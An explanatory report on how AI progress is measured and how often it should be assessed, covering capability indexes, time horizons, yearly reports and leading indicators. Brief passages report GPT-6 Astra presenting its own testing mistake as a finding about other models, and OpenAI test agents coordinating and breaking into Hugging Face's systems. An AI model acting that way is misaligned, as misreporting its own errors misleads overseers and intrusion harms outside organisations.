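# Monitoring AI progress when transformative capabilities may be only a few years away

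## What is measured, and who reports on it

Monitoring AI progress means regularly estimating how capable AI systems are and how fast they are improving. Research institutes, government bodies and AI companies all do some of this work. Testers usually give many systems the same tasks, score the results, and compare each new system with older ones. People use the scores in forecasts, companies' safety decisions and, increasingly, regulation.

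Interest in monitoring AI progress has grown with the spread of *short timelines*, the view that AI able to transform the economy or automate AI research may arrive within a few years. Anyone who takes that possibility seriously needs a fairly recent estimate of progress, because a year-old one may miss much of the change.

### The basic measures

A *model* is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude, and the *frontier* is the set of the most capable models at a given date, released or not. Outsiders mostly see the released ones. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra topped the best-known public ranking. Companies also have newer models in house, and leaving them out can change estimates of progress. When the testing nonprofit METR assessed Anthropic in October 2026, its figure for the company's benchmark trend was higher than the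 one Anthropic had published. According to Globaia, the main reason was that METR included newer unreleased models.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Most consist of questions or programming problems that a computer can mark, which makes them cheap to run and easy to repeat. Some are closer to ordinary work, such as one that the research institute Epoch AI built from jobs its staff do regularly, including designing graphics and planning research projects. Epoch graded the models by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over.

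The models may have earned that 65% by collecting the easier points, so it does not mean that AI is two thirds of the way to doing the job. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a text budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with the newer models, and none of the six met the standard for an employee.

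Ordinary benchmarks tend to make models look more capable, and Hong and colleagues list some reasons. Designers often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do rather than by what people can do, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for the test. Once the best models all score near the maximum, researchers call the benchmark *saturated*, because its scores no longer show which model is better.

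A *capability index* combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, so that new benchmarks can replace old ones as they become saturated. Epoch AI introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in October 2025. It draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and requires at least four results for each model. Its units are arbitrary, like degrees of temperature, and only differences between scores are meaningful. In Epoch AI's data of September 2026, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 126, Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 scores 130, and GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set the current record of 174 on its release on 9 November 2026. The previous high was 169, for GPT-6 Astra.

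Small gaps on the index deserve some caution. Epoch now attaches probabilities to its comparisons. It gives GPT-6 Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic also calculates its own version of the index, the AECI, which can include models that outsiders have never seen.

A *time horizon* puts capability into units that people recognise. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The measure dates from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper by researchers at METR and elsewhere. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* page describes the procedure. Testers run each model about eight times on every task in a collection, and have skilled people do the tasks to see how long they take. They then fit a curve that relates the model's chance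 of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write such a curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, p is the chance that the model succeeds, and b describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the time horizon. METR also reports a stricter version for 80% reliability, which is always shorter. If b were 1, for example, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon.

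A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though the model may finish them in minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* relies on more than a hundred software tasks, so its results don't cover work in general. On the original measurements, OpenAI's o3, a leading model of spring 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The newest measurements are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November and which covers public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the main result, that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The models still do worse than people on work that calls for judgment, where nobody can simply check the answer.

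*Pretraining loss* is measured at an earlier stage, when a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in seven would have a loss of ln 7, or about 1.95. Chinchilla, a large model that DeepMind described in 2022, has a loss close to that value, according to the formula its developers fitted.

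A model's loss, which measures how far its predictions of text are from the actual text, is an old measure, but the leading companies rarely publish it for their current models. Losses are also comparable only when the models predict the same text, split into tokens in the same way. They are useful for monitoring because they are available early, before a company has turned the raw model into a product, and because they change smoothly.

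### Level, speed and change of speed

A monitor can use these measures to try to determine how capable models are now, how fast they are improving, and whether that rate has changed. People often confuse these questions, so a headline about a record score can make them think progress has sped up when it has only continued at the same rate.

One careful round of tests is enough to measure the present level, and it places Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, give or take a few points. Measuring speed requires readings from several dates. Epoch AI fitted a straight line through the thirteen models that each held the record on release between September 2024 and June 2026, and found a rise of about 14 points a year. For time horizons, speed is more naturally expressed as a doubling time. Faisal's article gives roughly 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. The 2025 paper found a doubling about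 every seven months since 2019, or a little more than threefold growth a year, though with signs of faster growth since 2024.

Whether the rate has changed is the hardest of the three to establish, because it requires enough measurements to estimate the rate both before and after the supposed change. Epoch AI has made this comparison for the ECI. Models without a reasoning feature improved by about 6 points a year, compared with 14 for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024. An earlier Epoch report found that several measures of capability had accelerated around the same time. The evidence came largely from programming and mathematics, and Epoch warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify.

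Epoch's trend line, drawn from data of 1 September, gave an expected value of about 168 for the next record-setting model in mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 set the record that month with a score at the very top of that range, so the level was clearly higher than before and higher than the trend suggested. The score did not settle whether the speed of progress had also changed, and Bogaart and colleagues noted that it was "just one data point".

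A wrong assumption about the speed of progress can also distort a forecast more than a wrong measurement of the current level. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay about the jump in capability with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, considers what would happen if time horizons began to double every month. Starting from 87 hours, seven doublings give 11,136 hours by the end of 2026, which is more than five years of full-time work. The essay treats this as an unlikely case worth examining. METR's November figure for public models is far lower, at about a week. Halving the starting point would delay the essay's projection by only one month, so the assumed doubling time accounts for the difference between weeks and years.

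### How soon, and how much would change

A "short" timeline has no agreed cut-off. People usually mean years rather than decades, but they differ on what they expect to arrive, so two forecasters who both name 2029 may be predicting different things. Some forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Others forecast when AI will be able to carry out AI research without human help, or when it will change the economy as much as industrialisation did.

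Someone can accept that the current trend is fast without expecting it to speed up further. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a 2026 essay, takes the tenfold yearly growth as a sign of short timelines, with a median of three years to AGI, but expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. It argues that reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success, can grow very quickly while it uses only a small part of a company's computing budget, but has less room to grow once it uses a large part. The latest reported doubling time, 3.6 months, shows no slowdown.

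In its assessment of Anthropic, METR was more worried that progress would accelerate even faster. According to Globaia, METR considered this risk significant and saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the following twelve months. But METR's view of those bottlenecks had changed several times during the work, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust.

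*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, is the usual reference for longer timelines. It surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put that date at 2060. Both surveys came before reasoning models, so they are better evidence of how far expert opinion can move in a year than of what researchers think now.

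Another group accepts that AI is progressing rapidly but doubts that society will change as fast. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this will lead to superintelligence. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organisations than on capability, and they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

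Hong and colleagues also observe that AI's economic impact has grown more slowly than its benchmark scores, but explain it differently. Work that meets 65% of the requirements still needs a person to find and repair the faults, so it saves little. Once a model reliably meets the standard for a task, people hand the task over to it. This had already happened at Epoch with basic charts, which Fable 5.1 could usually produce acceptably in one try.

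If the quality of its work is holding AI back, its effects should spread quickly as models become good enough at one task after another. If organisations are holding it back, much of the delay will remain even then. Capability scores alone cannot show which explanation is right, so anyone monitoring AI's economic effects also needs to track what work people hand over to it.

### The yearly reports and the faster ones

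Two large public assessments appear once a year. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the AI safety summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, chairs it. More than a hundred experts contribute, advised by a panel that includes nominees of about thirty governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The experts review published research rather than run their own tests. They cover what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how developers and governments can manage them, and they record where experts disagree. The second and latest edition came out in February 2026.

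Stanford University's *AI Index* covers more topics and is more statistical. A small staff, overseen by a steering committee from universities and industry, gathers figures from public sources and data partners. The chapters range from research output and technical performance to investment, jobs, policy, education and public opinion. It is the source to use for long time series on subjects such as private investment or newly passed laws. The ninth edition, published in spring 2026, mainly describes 2025.

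Both reports take time to produce because they are broad and carefully reviewed. The highest ECI score was about 155 when the second *International AI Safety Report* came out and 174 nine months later. Bengio's team had already begun to fill the gap between editions with two shorter "Key Updates" in October and November 2025.

Several other bodies report more often, each on a narrower subject:

- Epoch AI maintains the ECI and data on chips, spending and AI use, and published four newsletter pieces between 28 September and 9 October 2026 alone.
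- METR measures time horizons and assesses risks at individual companies, some of which give it access to their models.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests individual new models, for instance on a 32-step hacking exercise that, according to *How good is Mythos?*, Claude Mythos Preview was the first to complete.
- The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, revises its forecasts of when AI will automate AI research as new evidence comes in.

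## Deciding how often to assess

Publishing once a year suits a subject that changes slowly, and it leaves time for careful review. Whether it suits AI depends on how quickly an estimate goes out of date, how long a change in the pace of progress takes to show in the data, and what each assessment costs. The *International AI Safety Report* concluded within nine months of its first edition that one report a year was too slow.

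### What changed between two editions

The first edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025, and its first Key Update, on capabilities and the risks that follow from them, came out on 15 October. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl listed what had changed since January. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than a hundred fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25%. The best score on FrontierMath, whose problems take experts hours or days, had risen from about 10% to about 25%. The time horizon for software tasks had grown from about 40 minutes in January to more than two hours in August. They also noted that effects on the labour market were limited, and that models still failed most of the time on realistic workplace tests such as simulated customer service.

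Even the Key Update was slightly out of date when it was published. It reported a best score of just over 60% on a set of real software-engineering problems, up from about 40% at the start of the year. By publication, the best score had passed 70%.

*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) followed in November, but it covered safeguards and risk management instead of capabilities. It reported that at least 12 companies had published safety frameworks, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and that skilled attackers could still get past a model's safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. There was therefore only one interim update on capabilities between the two editions.

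The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out on 3 February 2026. It dropped some topics from the first edition, including bias, privacy and copyright, to concentrate on risks at the frontier, and added forecasts and scenarios for 2030. It reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. It drew on evidence published before December 2025, so even the newest evidence was about two months old when the report came out. In February, Anthropic also released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's estimate of the longest 50% time horizon rose from about five hours to about twelve.

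Judgments about AI can go out of date, just as measurements can. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of "loss of control", by which they meant AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the UN panel's assessment of the incident. Bengio, who also co-chairs that panel, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present together in a real system. The panel's finding doesn't contradict the February statement, because people did stop the incident and the panel defines loss of control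 more broadly. But anyone relying on that statement in August would have been more reassured than the evidence justified.

When the second Key Update came out, Bengio said the aim was to "continually provide" decision-makers with timely updates. That seems not to have happened in 2026. *Second key update* (2025), a web page from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, still mentioned only two updates since January 2025 when the department revised it on 1 June 2026, and there is no sign of a third since then.

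### How quickly an estimate goes stale

A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months, so its growth depends heavily on d. Estimates of d for time horizons have been falling. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead were using 4 to 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and METR's November measurements imply about 3.6 months.

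The table shows the growth since an estimate's evidence cut-off. The last column is for a yearly report just before the next one comes out, assuming its evidence was two months old at publication.

| Doubling time | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 4 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times | 11 times |
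| 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 10 times | 15 times |

These figures are illustrations, and they make a yearly report look worse than it has to be, because a reader who knows the trend can extrapolate. If the reader knows that the doubling time is four months, multiplying a year-old figure by eight still gives a decent estimate. But a reader who assumes seven months when the truth is four will multiply by 3.3 instead, and the estimate will be about 2.4 times too low. How large the change looks also depends on the unit. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, where progress has looked more like a straight line, the same year shows up as a gain of about 14 points.

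Extrapolations by experts can also fail quickly. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, describes an example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). On 14 January 2026, she forecast the longest time horizon that any model would have on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. The best model at the time had a time horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December. She allowed for the possibility that the trend had sped up and chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40.

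The February estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 was still below her median, but it already accounted for more than half of the doublings she had expected for the whole year, with ten months to go. She also pointed out in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's collection that were estimated to take people more than eight hours. On 5 March, seven weeks after making the forecast, she called it much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

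METR's November result for public models was about 40 hours, which suggests that her correction may have gone too far. That figure is at the top of her January range and well short of 100 hours. The comparison is loose, since the November tasks may not match the ones she had in mind and the year was not yet over. Still, her January forecast needed revising within two months, and the revision relied heavily on one new model.

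### How long a change takes to show

More frequent readings should reveal a change in the rate of progress sooner, but by how much? Suppose that an index has been rising along a steady trend and then starts to rise faster. At first the gap between the index and its old trend is too small to tell apart from measurement error. A monitor therefore sets an alarm level, large enough that error alone will seldom reach it. Once the gap has grown to that size, nobody notices until the next reading. If the moment of crossing is equally likely to fall anywhere between two readings, the average wait is half the interval. Then the result has to be published. The average detection delay is therefore

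D = h/g + Δ/2 + L

where h is the alarm level in points, g is the extra growth per month, Δ is the interval between readings and L is the publication lag.

Suppose an index has been rising 14 points a year, about the recent trend of the ECI, and the rate doubles to 28. The gap between the index and its old trend then widens by 14 points a year. Suppose also that each reading has a typical error of 2 points and the alarm is set at a gap of 6 points. The gap takes 6/14 of a year, or 5.1 months, to reach that level, however often anyone measures the index.

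| Interval between readings | Gap reaches 6 points | Average wait for next reading | Delay before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 5.1 months | 6 months | 11.1 months |
| Quarterly | 5.1 months | 1.5 months | 6.6 months |
| Monthly | 5.1 months | 0.5 months | 5.6 months |
| Weekly | 5.1 months | 0.1 months | 5.3 months |

Quarterly readings detect the change four and a half months sooner than yearly ones. Monthly readings save one more month, and weekly readings only another week or two. By then nearly all the remaining delay comes from noise, so extra money would be better spent on improving the measurement. If the typical error fell from 2 points to 1, and the alarm level from 6 to 3, quarterly readings would catch the change after about 4.1 months, sooner than weekly readings with the old error.

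A monthly schedule might not produce a new reading every month. In the period behind Epoch's trend line, a new model set the ECI record roughly every seven or eight weeks, so in some months someone tracking released models would find the same model at the top. Readings of several different models can average out some of the noise, an effect the formula ignores. Repeating the same tests on the same model helps less, because any fault in the tests affects every result.

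The formula also assumes that the monitor knows the old trend exactly, and it leaves out the chance that a lucky or unlucky score triggers the alarm early or late. Formal break tests account for both. The formula is still useful for seeing what kind of change justifies frequent readings. Frequent readings help little with a small acceleration. If the rate rose by half instead of doubling, the gap would take more than ten months to reach 6 points however often the monitor took readings. For a sudden jump well above the alarm level, the first term disappears, and the delay before publication averages half the interval between readings. Yearly readings would then take six months on average to find the jump, and monthly readings about two weeks.

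Cutting one month from the time between testing and publishing reduces the delay as much as shortening the interval between assessments by two months, because the delay includes all of the publication lag but only half of the interval. In the example, a yearly report with the two-month lag of the second *International AI Safety Report* would have a delay of about 13 months. A quarterly report that took six months to write would have a slightly shorter delay, 12.6 months.

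### Working out the best interval

Assessments cost money and staff time, so the shortest interval isn't automatically the best. A simple model weighs that cost against the cost of relying on old information. Let c be the cost of one assessment. Suppose that an up-to-date estimate costs its users nothing in bad decisions, and that the cost per month rises by k for every month the estimate ages. Over an interval Δ the cost of staleness then adds up to kΔ²/2. Dividing both costs by the length of the interval gives the total cost per month:

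C = c/Δ + kΔ/2

The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises. Setting the derivative −c/Δ² + k/2 to zero gives the cheapest interval:

Δ = √(2c/k)

Businesses use a formula of the same form to decide how often to reorder stock. The best time for a new assessment is when the staleness cost that has built up since the last one, kΔ²/2, equals c, the cost of a new assessment.

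Suppose that a light assessment takes 20 working days to produce, and that for each month it ages, its users lose the equivalent of another 10 working days per month. The best interval between assessments is then √(2 × 20/10), or two months. On the same assumptions, a full report that took 720 working days would be worth producing every twelve months. So a yearly cycle can be right for a report with more than a hundred contributors but far too infrequent for a small set of measurements. Arguments about how often to assess AI often go wrong because people have different kinds of assessment in mind.

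Because the formula takes a square root, the interval is fairly insensitive to changes in k. If k is proportional to the rate of growth, a fall in the doubling time from 7 months to 3.6 nearly doubles k but shortens a twelve-month interval only to about eight and a half months. This helps because nobody knows k precisely. It depends on which decisions rely on the estimate and how much worse they get as the estimate ages. The assumption that the harm from an outdated estimate rises linearly is also doubtful. When capability grows exponentially, errors from a wrong growth rate compound, which is a reason to use a somewhat shorter interval than the formula gives.

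### Calendar dates or events

The discussion so far has assumed evenly spaced assessments, but the public frontier advances in steps, when companies release models. A team that tests each important model as it comes out avoids testing when there is nothing new, and avoids waiting for the next scheduled assessment, which takes half an interval on average. A fixed date can also fall just before a major release. After the second *International AI Safety Report* was published, a much stronger model came out the same month.

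Releases are a poor trigger on their own, though. Companies choose when to release a model, and may use it internally for months before the public sees it. A monitor waiting for release announcements would have missed the models that raised METR's estimate of Anthropic's trend. Slowdowns are also harder to see, because a monitor that tests only new releases produces few results when releases become rare, whereas a scheduled assessment records that the frontier hasn't moved. And if staff decide which releases are important enough to test, they will tend to pick the ones that already look impressive, so their results will exaggerate progress.

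Other events can justify an assessment too. The UN panel wrote its September brief because of the Hugging Face incident, about two months after it happened. Facts about the incident were still coming out during that time. In mid-August, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had been communicating and collaborating before the attack. An assessment published within a week of the incident would probably have left that out.

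The AI Futures Project's forecast updates illustrate both approaches. In April 2026 the group tentatively planned to publish every quarter. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the next update, was finished in mid-August, late because of other work, and changed the group's forecasts only slightly. The following update came less than three months later, when METR published new evidence on Anthropic's rate of progress, and changed the forecasts a great deal. This fits the general expectation that news arrives unevenly, though it is only one group's experience over one year.

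A monitor can easily combine the two kinds of trigger by testing every model from a leading company within, say, two weeks of release, and also running an assessment whenever three months have passed since the last one. The quarterly assessments reveal slowdowns and give researchers a regular data series. Testing unreleased models would require an agreement with the companies. A fixed schedule has a further advantage there, because it stops a company from choosing a flattering date.

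### Objections to frequent assessment

Assessments produced in less time usually get weaker review. For the yearly *International AI Safety Report*, subject experts comment on early drafts, and a combined draft then goes to senior advisers, to reviewers from industry and civil society, and to the panel that includes governments' nominees. No team could repeat all that consultation every month, but governments that took part in it will find it harder to dismiss the result. Tony Oweke, who has negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies need both scientific credibility and political legitimacy, and lose authority when they fail to balance the two.

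Publishing quickly doesn't have to mislead readers if they can tell a provisional result from a settled one. The UN panel labelled its September brief an "advance unedited version". *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a rushed November forecast, warned at the top that its modelling might contain errors and asked for corrections. Such labels help careful readers, but headlines tend to omit them, so a fast publication also needs to keep its claims modest.

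A second worry is that people will mistake noise for real change, because time-horizon estimates can be very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a more than twelvefold range, or about 3.6 doublings. At one doubling every four months, that is fourteen or fifteen months of progress. Cotra attributed this uncertainty to METR's collection having too few very long tasks, many with human completion times that were guessed rather than measured. The problem persists, and the title of a November paper by Kinniment and colleagues describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

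Early readings can also change without a new model release. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was running at roughly 65% of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario. By July, with more data, their preliminary figure was about 75%. Anyone who had treated the February figure as final would have somewhat underestimated the pace of progress, but measuring less often would not have made that figure more accurate. It helps instead to publish the uncertainty with each reading, correct old readings openly, and raise an alarm only at a level chosen in advance. A monitoring team that can't keep from announcing every change should probably report less often.

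Frequent assessment helps even institutions that act slowly, because the time they take to respond is added to the time it takes to detect a change. In the example of the doubled rate, a government that needs twelve months to pass a law would act about 23 months after the change with yearly readings and under 19 months after it with quarterly ones, not counting any publication lag. Faster institutions would save the same four and a half months, though slow ones may need the time more.

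The objection is stronger when decisions happen on fixed dates. If a budget is set every spring, three assessments in the summer and autumn may change nothing, and one good assessment just before the decision would be enough. Both international reports are already timed to meetings. Bengio's team timed the second edition for the AI summit in India, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out days before a UN meeting on AI governance in July 2026. The panel's next annual report is planned to inform a meeting in May 2027. Companies make decisions more often, such as whether to release a model or how to protect one they are using internally, and they can't wait for an assessment timed to a summit.

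Fatigue affects both the people who write assessments and the people who read them. The AI Futures Project, for example, promised quarterly updates and was soon late with one because of other work. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl observed that capabilities that would have seemed startling a year earlier had become footnotes in product updates, which made it harder for readers to keep a realistic sense of the growth rate. Frequent reports that all announce further progress could make it harder still. Most readers would find it less tiring to have a page of current figures they can look up when they need it, with a message only when something crosses the alarm level, than to get a new report every month. The few people who have to act on the figures can follow them more closely.

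One organisation can reduce most of these difficulties by publishing at two speeds. The UN panel has adopted that design, with an annual report and shorter briefs on fast-moving issues, and the *International AI Safety Report* had something similar in late 2025. The short reports can consist of a few measurements and a brief judgment, checked by a handful of people and open to correction. The slower report allows time for wide review and for evidence that takes long to collect, such as effects on jobs. It can also record which findings from the year's short reports held up. That would help readers judge how much weight to give the next short report, and give its writers a reason not to overstate a surprising score.

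## Choosing indicators and knowing what each one misses

Economists who follow the business cycle sort their statistics by timing. A *leading indicator* usually turns before the economy does. Building permits, for example, tend to fall ahead of a recession because builders apply for them months before hiring anyone. A *coincident indicator*, such as the number of people on payrolls, moves with the economy. A *lagging indicator*, such as the average length of unemployment, turns later. Leading indicators give the earliest warnings but also more false alarms. The economist Paul Samuelson joked in 1966 that the stock market had predicted nine of the last five recessions. Economists keep the slower indicators partly to check whether an early warning was right.

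The same sorting works for AI once we choose what the indicators should lead or lag, which here is the capability of frontier models. Companies order chips and build data centres before they train models, so their spending is a leading indicator. Benchmark scores and time horizons roughly coincide with capability, at least for the models that testers can access. Revenue lags because customers need time to find uses for a new model. For someone who mainly cares about jobs, though, benchmark scores are a leading indicator.

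Economists label indicators as leading or lagging based on a record of more than thirty American recessions since the 1850s. The AI data contain one or two clear changes of pace, so the labels below are based on how companies build and sell AI, and the indicators may move in a different order during the next speed-up. A leading indicator can also be published too late to give early warning. For example, a company sees its pretraining loss long before it has a product, but outsiders may learn the figure years later or never.

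In the table, *uplift* means how much more work a person gets done with AI than without it. The lag is the approximate time between the date a figure describes and its publication.

| Indicator | Timing | How often updated | Lag | Who can see it | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and capability indexes | Coincident | After most major releases | Days to weeks | Anyone | Unreleased models, and work that is hard to grade |
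| Time horizons | Coincident | After some major releases | Weeks to months | Anyone | Work that needs judgment, and models that outgrow the tasks |
| Pretraining loss | Leading | Constantly inside a company, rarely in public | Months or years for outsiders | Mostly the developer | Gains from reinforcement learning |
| Chips and data centres | Leading | Quarterly | One to three months | Partly public | How well companies use the hardware |
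| Revenue and adoption | Lagging | Monthly or quarterly | One to three months | Partly public | AI that developers use themselves |
| Measured uplift | Coincident | Once or twice a year | Several months | Anyone, after publication | People and tasks that stay out of the trial |
| Self-reported uplift | Coincident | Every few months | Weeks | Mostly the developer | People's mistakes about their own speed |
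| Expert panels | Leading | About monthly | Weeks | Anyone | Facts that no panel member knows |
| Prediction markets | Leading | Continuously | None | Anyone | Anything outside the wording of the contract |
| Asset prices | Leading | Continuously | None | Anyone | Which piece of news moved the price |
| Measures from inside a lab | Leading or coincident | No fixed schedule yet | About two months for Anthropic's compute figures | The developer, and outsiders it admits | Whatever the company's own categories leave out |

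### Benchmarks and indexes

A capability index is the natural starting point because it covers many models and anyone can check it. Its weaknesses come mostly from the benchmarks it combines. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* notes some evidence that training for the test is more common among open-weight models, which anyone can download. The gap between those models and the best closed ones may therefore be wider than the index suggests. Developers can also report only their flattering results. Epoch counters this by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which publish unflattering results too.

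The shortage of hard tests is a bigger problem at the frontier. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's version of the index, reports that most benchmarks were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain. The choice of benchmarks also affected the result, and few evaluations linked Anthropic's internal data to the public data. According to the notes, the index is also backward-looking. Its slope reflects the work that went into building a model, so it can't yet reflect what that model will contribute to the next one.

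When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that ratio, 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every 4.3 months, fairly close to METR's latest figure of 3.6 months. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because both measures rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark. If progress on other work were much slower, neither would show it.

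### How a time horizon is fitted, and what happens when it runs out of tasks

The curve behind a time horizon, introduced earlier, becomes a straight line when p is turned into odds and the logarithm is taken:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b(ln h − ln t)

A computer searches for the values of h and b that make the observed successes and failures most probable. The search uses the results from all the tasks, including those far from the horizon, so a few odd results on long tasks can change h considerably.

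According to *How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, yet its estimated 50% horizon was 59 minutes. The two-to-four-hour range had only six tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests, and the model failed them all, which lowered the whole curve. The essay suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training the model on hacking for safety reasons, in which case the horizon partly reflected company policy.

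According to the same essay, only 14 tasks fall between one and four hours, the range through which the frontier moved in 2025, so solving one more would raise a model's success rate there by seven percentage points. The task subjects were also public, so a company that wanted a longer horizon could train on cybersecurity contests and machine-learning exercises. Companies already have commercial reasons to do this training, so they could inflate the measure unintentionally.

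The essay also argued that choosing a logistic curve almost guaranteed an exponential trend. A METR employee, replying in a personal capacity, fitted a different curve and still got an exponential. The employee's explanation was that the tasks' lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, while models' raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate. This answers the objection to the curve, but it also shows how much the units matter. For example, a commenter pointed out that Claude Opus 4.5 had about twice the time horizon of GPT-5, although their raw scores were 75% and 70%.

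*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) suggests that METR's doubling times are much more reliable than the time horizons themselves. METR takes the human time for a task from the average of the successful attempts. The check allowed for uncertainty in those times and for the people who failed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested and could change the doubling time.

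Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that equal multiples of human time are not equally hard for AI. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Someone monitoring time horizons could mistake a quick rise through the easier range for an acceleration in AI progress, or a slower rise after it for a slowdown.

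The method breaks down when models can complete most of even the longest tasks. Suppose the longest tasks take people eight hours and a model solves 80% of them. The horizon is then longer than any task in the data, and the curve puts it at h = 8 × 4^(1/b) hours. That is 58 hours if b is 0.7, 32 if b is 1, and 20 if b is 1.5. With b at 1, a rise in the success rate from 80% to 90% would lengthen the horizon from 32 hours to 72. In such cases the estimate depends mainly on the assumed shape of the curve and on a handful of tasks.

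METR reached this stage early in 2026. Most tasks used in the original calculation took people eight hours or less, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, called even the enlarged collection "nearly saturated". Longer tasks are slow and expensive to prepare. Two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, and models keep improving in the meantime. METR also has limited staff, so it may publish a model's horizon some time after release, or skip the model.

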